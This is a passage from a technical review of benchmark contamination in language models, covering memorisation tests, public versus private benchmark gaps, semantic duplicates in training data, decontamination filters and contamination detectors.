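| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 59.2 | 50.0 | 58.3 | 53.9 | 27.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.1 | 35.4 | 24.3 | 26.1 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 42.7 | 35.4 | 29.6 | 30.4 | 13.6 |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | 28.0 | 30.5 | 27.0 | 23.5 | 11.8 |
| MetaMath-13B | 32.3 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.8 | 5.7 |
| o1-mini (closed) | 93.9 | 93.3 | 94.8 | 97.4 | 78.5 |

Results on the training problems confirm that the method can detect memorisation. MetaMath-13B solved 53 of the 164 original training problems but only 12 after the simple change. On test problems, it solved 6 before the change and 9 after. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each lost between 9 and 10 points on the training problems.

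The Qwen model scored 4 points lower on the test problems after the simple change, a difference of 5 problems out of 115 that could easily be chance. Llama scored 2 points higher.

This is evidence about whether Qwen2.5 has memorised the answers to MATH or only the questions. Its base model can probably recite between a third and a half of MATH-500. If the post-trained model had got a third of its correct test answers by repeating memorised ones, its score should have dropped by about 19 points after the simple change. The result doesn't rule out that the model memorised worked solutions and followed the same steps with new numbers. It also isn't direct evidence about the base model.

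The strongest models had mixed results on the simple change. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 87.8% on both versions and o1-mini improved slightly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 88.2% to 82.8% and GPT-4o from 67.0% to 62.0%. An earlier set of MATH variants produced relative drops of 58% to 80%, and Huang and colleagues see their own much smaller drops as a sign of progress in newer models.

The hard change lowered every model's score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct fell from 58.8% to 27.2% overall and o1-mini from 94.3% to 78.5%. But these problems are harder by design, so the drop reflects both memorisation and the added difficulty. To separate the two, the researchers read wrong answers to problems whose easier versions the model had solved. They attributed about 40% of these errors for o1-mini and 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to memorisation, though they inspected only 20 cases.

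They also found that putting the original problem and its solution in the prompt can make models do worse on the hard version. A model can therefore misapply a method it has only just read, so this mistake need not come from training data.

### Strict marking exaggerates the effect

*VAR-MATH* reports much bigger losses, largely because of how it marks answers. Each problem has up to five variants. The loose score averages accuracy across them. The strict score, which Yao and colleagues recommend, gives credit only if the model solves every variant. A model with an 80% chance of solving each of five variants would solve all five only 0.8⁵ = 33% of the time, even if it had memorised nothing.

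Results on the 2023 AMC were as follows (in %):

| Model | Original problems | Variants, loose | Variants, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.9 | 22.7 | 2.0 |
| Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | 58.3 | 49.9 | 28.9 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 65.6 | 54.4 | 36.8 |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 73.9 | 72.0 | 57.0 |
| Light-R1-7B-DS | 78.6 | 75.8 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 33.4 | 27.4 | 3.1 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 92.3 | 85.7 | 69.8 |

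Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 36.9% on the original problems. Its loose score is 14 points lower, which is a fairer comparison than its strict score of 2.0%. The strict score would be only 0.7% even if the model had a 36.9% chance on every variant of every problem.

The pattern of losses in the strict results also doesn't fit leaked answers. The 7-billion-parameter models lost an average of 47.9% of their score on the 2023 AMC, 58.8% on AIME 2024 and 72.9% on AIME 2025. If leaks were the main cause, the loss should be smallest on AIME 2025, which came out after the Qwen2.5 models. Low starting scores explain the order better, because a model that rarely solves a problem will almost never solve five versions of it.

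On the loose score, the 7-billion-parameter models lost between 2 and 14 points on the AMC. Their scores on the original problems had standard deviations of 3 to 6 points, so the smallest losses are within the noise. The larger losses are consistent with the evidence from partial prompts that memory helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B on this contest. Small models that researchers had deliberately contaminated dropped much further, solving almost no MATH problems once the numbers changed. DeepSeek-R1-0528, a much stronger open-weight model, solved all the original AMC problems and still scored 96.4% under the strict rule.

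### Is an altered problem simply harder?

Contest authors tend to choose numbers that work out neatly, and replacing them can make the arithmetic harder. Yao and colleagues tried to keep the difficulty the same, but harder arithmetic could still account for some of the 14-point loss. The simple versions in *MATH-Perturb* apply the same kind of rewriting to training and test problems, but several models lost points only on the training problems, so harder arithmetic can't fully explain those losses.

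*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) keeps the numbers and the answer the same but scrambles the text of AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 problems in 13 ways, for example by reversing the order of the words or interleaving them with the words of another problem. The prompt explains how to undo the scrambling. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still did well, while Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the prompts. The five open-weight models, which included Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 and gpt-oss-120b, did much worse, with average drops of up to 54%.

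The drop in accuracy on scrambled problems is poor evidence of memorisation, because unscrambling is an extra task. It also uses up tokens, and Golikov and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it ran past the limit of about 32,000. In a second experiment, they gave models several ordinary problems in one prompt and marked only the last. The open-weight models again lost accuracy, although nothing was scrambled. They conclude that a model's own earlier reasoning distracts it, which would lower scores on long tasks whether or not the model had seen the problems before.

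*MemoReason* (2026) provides a better control, from outside mathematics. It tests reasoning about documents in which fictitious names replace the real ones. The replacement changes the answers to some questions but not others. All nine models did significantly worse on questions whose answers changed, but only three did significantly worse on the rest. If fictitious documents were just harder to follow, models should have done worse on both kinds of question. Remembered facts probably interfered with the new answers, although an unfamiliar name may also be harder to produce than a familiar one.

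Researchers can also change a question's wording without changing its answer. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* did this with 100 MMLU questions. Paraphrasing lowered Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 83.3% to 69.8% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 77.1% to 63.5%, while GPT-4o's rose from 58.8% to 67.7%. GPT-4o had written the paraphrases, which may have given it an advantage. DeepSeek-R1 scored 29% on the original questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the marking was probably faulty. These results are too weak to show that Qwen3 or Llama 3.3 relied on familiar wording.

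### Changing the rules of arithmetic

*MATHEMAGIC* goes further by changing the rules of arithmetic so that the usual answers are wrong. It takes calculations from GSM8K solutions and applies one of nine altered rules. For example, 123 + 10 becomes 1,230 if "+" means multiplication, or 138 if the rule is to add 5 to every result. A program generates new questions for each test, so a memorised list of answers can't help.

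O'Brien and colleagues either explained the new rule to the model or left it to infer the rule from examples. With the rule explained and no examples, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 63.5%, the 72-billion-parameter version 81.7% and GPT-5 83.7%. With 512 examples and no explanation, they scored 38.7%, 51.1% and 87.2%, respectively. A model that ignored the new rule and did standard arithmetic would score about 20%, because both methods sometimes give the same answer.

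The mathematics version of Qwen2.5 was worse at inferring rules than the general-purpose version. After 64 examples, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 20.4%, about what a model would score by using standard arithmetic, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 34.7%. Extra training in mathematics seems to have made the model less flexible. But any model trained heavily on ordinary arithmetic might stick to it, even if it had never seen a GSM8K question. The result is therefore evidence of a strong habit, and we can't determine from it whether the benchmark leaked.

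### How far open-weight models trail on private tests

A private benchmark avoids the problem of rewriting questions, because its questions were never on the web. If leaked questions raise the public scores of open-weight models more than those of closed models, open-weight models should fall further behind on private tests.

A May 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks found that the best open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind the closed frontier on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. It set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5 points apart, and measured how long after the first closed model an open-weight model passed each one. OpenAI's o1-preview, for instance, passed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek R1 reached in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Some of the eight "private" benchmarks were only partly private, and some of the older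 scores came from the developers themselves.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used an index that combines many benchmarks to estimate that open-weight models lagged closed ones by four months from January to May 2026. It had found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as level with an older closed one unless the closed model is significantly better. Requiring the open-weight model to score higher increases the lag from four months to six. That two-month increase is about half the difference between public and private benchmarks in the other comparison.

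### The US government's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. DeepSeek's own results put the model roughly level with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were about two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had fixed its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which the model did badly.

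| Benchmark | Access | DeepSeek V4 Pro (%) | GPT-5.4 mini (%) | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) | GPT-5.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 97 | 90 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Public | 96 | 93 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 96 | 92 | 94 | 99 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 90 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
| FrontierScience | Public | 74 | 74 | 72 | 79 |
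| SWE-bench Verified (software) | Public | 74 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | Public | 32 | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| PortBench (software) | Private | 44 | 41 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Semi-private | 46 | – | 63 | 79 |

CAISI combined these results with a method from educational testing called item response theory. It gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the chance of success is

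*p*ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

On CAISI's published scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task DeepSeek solves half the time, Opus should succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. The formula assumes a single number describes a model's ability. If a model does better on public tests than its general ability predicts, its score averages the two levels, and its true lag on unfamiliar work is larger.

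DeepSeek V4 Pro matched or beat Opus 4.6 on the mathematics tests but trailed it by 16 points on PortBench and 17 on ARC-AGI-2. Leaked test questions would produce this pattern, but the table also contains evidence against that explanation. Almost every mathematics score is above 90%, which leaves little room for a gap to appear. DeepSeek also trailed by 14 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. GPT-5.4 mini, a closed model, scored nearly the same as DeepSeek on both SWE-bench Verified and PortBench, so PortBench may separate strong models from weaker ones better than SWE-bench Verified does.

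Two months later another open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, had a similar result. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it scored 75.3% on the public SWE-bench Verified and 41.7% on the private PortBench. GPT-5.5 scored 6 points higher on the first and 36 points higher on the second. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7's and 4.8's, but on PortBench it scored well below the older Opus 4.6. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

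### Other causes of the gap

Developers can tune a model towards public tests even if none of the questions leak. They can train it on similar tasks, as the Tulu team did for IFEval, or keep whichever training recipe raises the published scores. They also choose which results to publish, which could explain some of the difference between DeepSeek's account and CAISI's. A private test removes the benefit of leaked questions and most of the benefit of tuning, so we can't tell from a lower private score which of them mattered.

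Faulty hosting can make open-weight models look worse than they are. People who run private benchmarks often avoid a Chinese developer's own service to keep their questions secret, and the other companies that host the model may introduce small errors. Faulty hosting is unlikely to explain CAISI's results, because CAISI ran both models on cloud servers it controlled and reproduced the developers' published scores on GPQA-Diamond, and for GLM-5.2 on AIME 2026 as well. Set-up can still matter, since GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplies. CAISI's checks did not cover long software tasks, where the surrounding tools and the token budget could make a larger difference.

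The lag varies with the subject and the period as well as with access to the questions. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the reasoning category had the largest gap, but all three of its benchmarks were private, so the effects of secrecy and subject are hard to separate. In cybersecurity, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind on its own tests, down from 6 to 10 months for earlier releases. Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives a similar figure for the newer GLM-5.3.

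*When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a study presented at the ICML conference in 2026, found that private benchmarks saturate (the best models' scores bunch together near the top) as fast as public ones. This is evidence against the idea that secrecy keeps a benchmark useful, because private tests should last longer if leaked questions drove most of the progress on public ones. But saturation depends on the best models from any developer, and those are mostly closed. Open-weight models could still be further behind on private tests than on public ones.

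The available data therefore show a difference between public and private benchmarks, and contamination probably contributes to it, but none of these comparisons shows how much. They also measure only how much more open-weight models benefit from public tests than closed models do. If leaks raised both groups' scores equally, open-weight models would lag by the same amount on public and private benchmarks.

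### Closed models recall test items too

Closed models benefit from leaks, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks based on real bugs and feature requests in public Python projects. A model sees the issue description and the code from before the fix, and its changes must pass hidden tests.

OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three closed models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about each task. GPT-5 was given the task description and the official fix, and could change its approach over 15 turns. All three models reproduced details that were very unlikely to be guesses. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash output the corrected line of code and its exact position in the file. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function involved in another fix and reproduced a programmer's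 comment word for word.

An interrogator model with access to the answer could give it away, so OpenAI used a second model to check the strongest cases for hints and then reviewed the published examples by hand. The audit shows that each model had been exposed to at least some of the material, but it doesn't give a recall rate for comparing closed models with open-weight ones.

The models may also have learned the fixes from the projects themselves. The fix Gemini recalled is from Django, a widely used tool for building websites, and the one Claude recalled is from Astropy, a library for astronomers. Any model trained on public code was probably trained on both projects, and keeping the benchmark private would not have prevented that.

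Flaws in the tasks made this prior knowledge more useful. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the benchmark. Some hidden tests required details that the description never mentioned, so a model that has memorised the project's history can outscore a model that is better at programming but lacks that knowledge. One Django task, for example, required a parameter called "edit_only". GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this parameter was probably introduced around version 4.1, and included it in its solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible.

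OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where the same kind of questioning found fewer and milder cases of recall. OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reviews the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro and estimates that about 30% are broken. The best model score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of the broken tasks have tests so weak that incomplete fixes pass, so a benchmark with less contamination can still give misleading scores.

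## Can training data give a test away without copying it?

Developers usually decontaminate training data by searching it for runs of words that also occur in a test. This finds copies, but it can miss semantic duplicates, which are texts that teach the solution to a test item without sharing any long run of words with it. A February 2026 study by Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one semantic duplicate in Olmo 3's training data for every task in the coding benchmark MBPP.

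### How a word-matching filter works

The best-known filter looks for overlaps of 13 words. A program stores every run of 13 words in each test item, then removes any training text that contains one of those runs. OpenAI used this length for GPT-3 in 2020. According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), this kind of matching dominates in practice because it is simple and works on very large datasets.

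A 40-word question contains 28 runs of 13 words. Changing only the 13th, 26th and 39th words breaks all 28, because it leaves no unchanged stretch longer than 12 words. Most paraphrases change far more than that, and a translation changes everything. A shorter window would catch more paraphrases but would also match stock phrases. With a seven-word window, for instance, the filter would remove every text containing "Express your answer as a common fraction". According to the survey, filters that add a second condition, as Qwen's developers did for Qwen2.5-Math, are promising but not universally applicable.

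The list-flattening task from MBPP shows how little a test item and its semantic duplicate can have in common on the surface:

| | Test item in MBPP | Text in Olmo 3's midtraining data |
|---|---|---|
| Description | "Write a function to flatten a given nested list structure" | Input: "A list that may contain other lists"; output: "A flattened list of all elements" |
| Names in the code | `list1`, `result_list`, `stack` | `nested_list`, `flattened_list`, `element` |
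| Method | Keeps unfinished lists in a stack, takes items from the end and reverses the result | Goes through the items in order and calls itself on each inner list |
| Result for [1, [2, [3, 4]], 5] | [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] | [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] |

The two texts share no run of close to 13 words. The MBPP description is only 10 words long, so a 13-word filter would miss even a verbatim copy unless the copy included part of the solution.

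### Searching Olmo 3's data by meaning

To find texts like this, Spiesberger and colleagues used an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers, or vector. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors **a** and **b** is the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The cosine similarity of two texts' vectors is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. The researchers computed vectors for a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining and midtraining data and for all the data used to post-train Olmo 3 Instruct. They compared these with four benchmarks: MBPP, CodeForces (competitive programming problems), ZebraLogic and MuSR (murder mysteries to solve).

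Two texts can be highly similar just because they share a topic. For MBPP and CodeForces, the researchers therefore gave Gemini 3 Flash up to 100 close matches per test item from each of five training datasets and asked whether each match was a semantic duplicate. Gemini 3 Pro then rechecked the pairs that Gemini 3 Flash flagged. Every MBPP task had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. The search found none for MuSR.

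The MBPP result is unsurprising, because MBPP consists of short tasks that beginners often write. The CodeForces figure is less certain. The researchers call it a lower bound, since they searched only part of the data and the judge missed some duplicates, but false alarms inflate it. On 190 pairs the researchers labelled by hand, Gemini 3 Flash wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates. Even if the second check cut that rate to 1.4%, a problem with 100 candidates and no real duplicate would still have a 76% chance of at least one false match (1 − 0.986¹⁰⁰). When the researchers looked only at the closest match, which leaves much less room for false alarms, 28.4% of CodeForces problems and about 90% of MBPP tasks had a duplicate.

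The researchers then rebuilt several published filters and ran them on the duplicate pairs they had confirmed. The table shows the share that each filter removed (in %):

| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: shared strings of 50 characters | 6.52 | 0.27 |
| GPT-3: shared runs of 13 words | 6.09 | 0.10 |
| Olmo 3: full procedure | 5.83 | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5: full procedure | 0.78 | 0.04 |
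| All methods tested, combined | 10.87 | 0.57 |

The same filters would probably remove a larger share of duplicates from unfiltered data. The Olmo team had already filtered its midtraining and post-training data, so many of the duplicates that a word-matching filter can catch were gone before the search began. The table is still good evidence that a developer who runs a standard filter will leave most semantic duplicates in place.

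Other models may have been exposed to more reworded test items than Olmo 3, whose pretraining data contains relatively little reworded text. Some developers now produce such text on a huge scale. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, describes training data with about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, including worked reasoning for 250 million mathematics problems. With that many problems, some are likely to match a test item in substance, even if nobody intended it.

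### What models gain from semantic duplicates

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 Instruct on duplicates of one half. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked reasoning for these training examples. The researchers then tested the model on the original items from both halves and on a related control benchmark. For comparison, they also fine-tuned it on the texts in Olmo 3's data that were most similar to the benchmark without being duplicates. Accuracy was as follows (in %):

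| Benchmark and training data | Half used for duplicates | Other half | Control benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSR** (control: TrueDetective) | | | |
| No fine-tuning | 66.0 | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| Semantic duplicates, most altered | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| **ZebraLogic** (control: ARC-Challenge) | | | |
| No fine-tuning | 36.9 | 36.9 | 50.1 |
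| Exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| Semantic duplicates, paraphrased | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| Semantic duplicates, most altered | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| **MBPP** (control: HumanEval) | | | |
| No fine-tuning | 46.4 | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

After the model trained on half of MuSR, its accuracy on the other half rose by up to 22 points, as much as on the half it had trained on. Its score on TrueDetective, a related benchmark, hardly changed. The researchers call this shallow generalisation, meaning that the model improves on unseen items from the same benchmark but not on related benchmarks.

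The gain on the other half can't come from recalling answers, because the model trained on no duplicates of those items. For that half, the fine-tuning data provided practice on problems of the same type, with worked solutions from a stronger model. The comparison with similar texts doesn't change this reading, because Olmo 3's data contained nothing like a MuSR mystery. Even the closest texts were quite different and gave the model little relevant practice.

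The evidence that these gains are shallow depends on the control benchmarks, which Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge are weak. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where random guessing gives about 24%. If the test is far too hard for the model, the score may stay flat even when the model's detective reasoning has improved. ARC-Challenge tests science, so a flat score there gives little information about skill at logic puzzles. HumanEval is the best of the three controls because, like MBPP, it tests short Python tasks, and the model scored well on it from the start. The model's HumanEval score rose by 12 points after it was trained on semantic duplicates of MBPP. In the one comparison with a suitable control, the model therefore seems to have become better at programming more generally.

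ZebraLogic fits the pattern worst. Training on semantic duplicates hardly helped, and the most altered ones lowered the score by more than 8 points, perhaps because the puzzles were too different from the test. Olmo 3 had also already trained on many of the original puzzles, so neither half was new to it.

### Scores at realistic rates of contamination

Fine-tuning on nothing but duplicates is an extreme case, so the researchers also estimated how common duplicates are. For a given MBPP task, about 40% of the texts they sampled from the most similar 0.1% of the data were semantic duplicates. This gives 0.4 × 0.001, or 4 duplicates of a given task in every 10,000 training examples. They applied the same rate to MuSR, which had no duplicates in the data. In a set of 10,000 ordinary examples, they replaced 500 with four semantic duplicates of each of 125 mysteries. They fine-tuned three base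 models on this set and on a clean one.

After ten passes through the data, the models trained on duplicates led the clean ones by the following margins (in points):

| Base model | Mysteries with duplicates | Other mysteries |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.3 | 11.4 |

All six differences were statistically significant. The result for Olmo 3 is the least stable. After five passes, Olmo 3 had no lead on the other mysteries, and part of its later lead arose because the clean model's accuracy fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. Both Qwen models already had a significant lead after five passes. Exact copies raised their scores on the other mysteries about as much as semantic duplicates did.

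The rate is realistic for MBPP, but it may be far too high for murder mysteries or competition mathematics, which people write much less often than beginners' Python. The researchers also duplicated half of the benchmark at once, so 1 in 20 training examples was a MuSR mystery. The experiment shows that a modest amount of such practice can add about 10 points to a score, but not that ordinary training data contains that much for most benchmarks.

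### Leaks in two open models

Test items have also leaked into the training data of real models. Spiesberger and colleagues report that the ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data made up at least 49.5% of the test, and at least 70% of its puzzles with a grid of 4 × 4 or larger. A word-matching filter can detect copies like these, so the Olmo team presumably misapplied its filter.

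Olmo 3 Instruct scored 18% on ZebraLogic after supervised fine-tuning, 28.4% after preference tuning and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. The researchers found no duplicates in the preference-tuning data, so they attribute the first rise to better reasoning. They think direct training on the test puzzles probably caused the second. If so, exposure to half the test added at most about 4.5 points, unless the score would otherwise have fallen. That is less than the 10.4 points the model gained from preference tuning.

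Another leak involved reworded questions. In July 2026, a German research consortium released Soofi S, an open model for German and English. Shortly afterwards, people examining its published data found paraphrased questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test, including some from its widely used subset, GPQA Diamond. Some of the paraphrases were in English and others in machine-translated German. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) confirmed the finding in their revised technical report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*.

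The questions came from a dataset called QA-base. The developers had built it by paraphrasing the training questions of 25 benchmarks, which is a legitimate way to give a model practice. But GPQA has only test questions, and on the data-sharing site Hugging Face they have the default label "train". The developers' program selected data by label, so it included the test. The same mistake affected the benchmarks TruthfulQA, BLiMP and Inverse Scaling, which the consortium did not use to evaluate the model.

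Nobody noticed the leak during training. The model's GPQA Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4% in the phase that included QA-base, which made up only about 0.05% of that phase's data. Scores on uncontaminated tests rose too, by 18.3 points on HumanEval and 9.0 on the science and technology part of MMLU. Droste and colleagues conclude that reworded questions, spread thinly through the data, can raise a score and look just like real progress.

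The Decoder reported in *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) that Soofi S initially led Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture, by 9.6 points on GPQA Diamond, but by only about 1 point on ARC-Challenge and on the science and technology part of MMLU. This suggests that much of the GPQA lead came from the leaked questions. However, Soofi S also led by 15 points on a 500-problem mathematics test, so large differences between the two models can have other causes. Only a version trained without the leaked questions could show how much they raised the GPQA score.

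The consortium withdrew its GPQA results, recalculated the averages for all the models it had compared and released a corrected dataset. Its program now checks each source against a list of verified training sets, which should prevent the same mistake. It also screens the final data for sequences of words that appear in its tests, but this would probably miss many paraphrases like the ones that leaked.

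Project members, including Nicolas Flores-Herr of the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, replied to the criticism by arguing that the incident supports open development, since outsiders could find the problem only because the data was published. According to The Decoder, a test on private questions confirmed the model's other results, though Ellamind, the company that ran the test, belongs to the consortium.

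Outsiders found both leaks by reading the training data, which they can't do for Qwen or Llama, so a model with no known leaks may just have data that nobody outside the company has searched. Spiesberger and colleagues rightly warn that concluding Olmo 3 is unusually contaminated would be unfair and would give developers a reason to keep their data secret.

### Eight ways to clean mathematics data

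Some developers now clean their data with the same combination of similarity search and model judge. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report from Nvidia, describes using it to check post-training data against 30 benchmarks. Another reason to check, according to the report, is that developers use benchmark scores to decide which version of a model to keep, so contamination can lead them to keep a worse one.

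A broader filter can also remove legitimate training problems. Xin (2026), in *What Should We Remove?*, measured how often this happens in sixteen public collections of mathematics problems for RLVR, with 1.67 million problems in total. The audit compared them with MATH-500, GSM8K, a 40-problem AMC set and the AIME papers of 2024, 2025 and 2026. It evaluated eight rules for deciding what to remove:

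- **Exact** removes problems whose text is the same or nearly the same as a test question, ignoring formatting.
- **Word overlap** also removes problems that share at least half of their 13-word runs with a test question, or a large share of their wording overall.
- **Similarity** extends the word-overlap rule to any problem whose cosine similarity to a test question reaches a threshold. The audit tried five thresholds, from 0.80 to 0.98.
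- **Judge** removes exact matches and problems that a language model considers the same as a test question or a more general version of it. Stricter similarity rules cover the pairs that the model did not judge.

Two reviewers labelled 594 pairs of training and test problems without knowing which rules had flagged them. They agreed on 89.4% of the pairs, and a third review settled the rest. Xin used these labels to estimate each rule's precision, the share of flagged pairs that were contaminated, and its recall, the share of contaminated pairs that it flagged. One group of pairs was used to choose a threshold, and a held-out group from three separate collections was used to check the results. The reviewers also examined every match for a separate sample of 80 training problems to see which removals were mistakes.

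| Rule | Precision, first group (%) | Precision, held-out group (%) | Recall, held-out group (%) | Problems removed from all collections | Mistaken removals in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100 | 100 | 7 | 82 | none removed |
| Word overlap | 18 | 70 | 30 | 1,021 | 1 of 4 |
| Similarity ≥ 0.98 | 21 | 70 | 30 | 1,106 | 1 of 4 |
| Similarity ≥ 0.95 | 21 | 82 | 63 | 1,491 | 1 of 5 |
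| Similarity ≥ 0.90 | 22 | 67 | 88 | 2,720 | 3 of 7 |
| Similarity ≥ 0.85 | 11 | 28 | 97 | 7,701 | 19 of 25 |
| Similarity ≥ 0.80 | 5 | 16 | 99 | 16,067 | 52 of 59 |
| Judge | 95 | 98 | 98 | 1,314 | 0 of 6 |

Exact matching made no mistakes but found only 7% of the contamination. Lowering the similarity threshold to 0.80 found nearly all of it, but 88% of the sampled removals were mistakes. Xin had decided in advance to accept a threshold only if its precision reached 90% in the first group, with uncertain cases counted as errors. None of the five thresholds came close. The judge did much better, but it also missed the target once uncertain cases were counted as errors, with 81% precision in the first group.

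Precision for the word-overlap rule was 18% in one group and 70% in the other, so a filter that works well on one collection may work badly on another. The recall figures cover only pairs that the audit's own search found, and that search used a similarity cut-off of 0.80 for matches by meaning. It would miss a reworded problem that fell below the cut-off and shared little wording with the original, so the true recall of every rule could be lower.

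Whether a removal was a mistake also depends on the definition of contamination. The reviewers counted a problem as legitimate if it had the same structure as a test question but different numbers and a different answer. Under Spiesberger and colleagues' definition, many such problems would be semantic duplicates, because a model that learns to solve them can also solve the test question. For example, the two versions of the MATH problem about Krista's savings differ only in the target amount. Training on one of them would count as legitimate in the audit but as contamination in the Olmo study.

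The broadest filter may still be worth using for a developer who wants test scores to reflect performance on unfamiliar problems. It removed less than 1% of the 1.67 million problems, and those it removed by mistake were mostly closely related to test questions. Xin did not train any models on the cleaned data, so the effect of losing those problems is unmeasured.

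## Does later training hide contamination?

Outsiders who can't search a model's training data have to look for traces of leaked questions in the finished model. By then the model has usually gone through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which change the behaviour that detectors rely on. The partial-prompt test, for example, finds little evidence of contamination in the R1-Distill models, although they descend from a model that recites many MATH-500 questions. In controlled experiments, a short stage of reinforcement learning made several other detectors much less accurate, while the models kept most of their inflated scores.

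### What other detectors measure

Many detectors use the probability that a model gives to a text. Training raises the probability of the training text, so an unusually high probability may be a sign of exposure. Min-K% uses only the least probable tokens, because a text the model has seen should contain few very improbable ones. Both methods work only if some threshold separates seen texts from unseen ones, but simple or conventional texts also get high probabilities. LiRA corrects for this by comparing the model with a second one, which must not have seen the text.

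Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024), in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, reviewed 50 papers on detection and tested three of the assumptions behind the methods. On data that models had seen in pretraining, the methods could do about as badly as random guessing. If the unseen texts are newer than the seen ones, a detector may pick up the change in topics rather than whether the model has seen a text.

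A different test uses the order of the questions in a benchmark's published file. A model that trained on the file may assign the questions a higher probability in that order than in a shuffled one. The test assumes that an uncontaminated model would show no such difference, but Fu and colleagues doubt this assumption for reasoning and coding tasks. AIME problems, for instance, get harder through the exam, so an uncontaminated model might also assign the published order a higher probability. The test would probably miss questions that the model trained on one at a time, from forum pages or shuffled fine-tuning data.

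CoDeC, a test from Nvidia, measures how a model's confidence changes when the prompt includes a related example. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, compute the average log-probability of a text's tokens twice. The model sees the text *x* alone, and then with another item from the same dataset in front of it. The difference is

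Δ(*x*) = logprob_in-context(*x*) − logprob_baseline(*x*)

The example usually helps a model that was not trained on the dataset, because it shows the style and format. A model that was trained on the dataset gains little from the example, and the extra text may disrupt its recall. The CoDeC score is the percentage of items for which Δ is negative.

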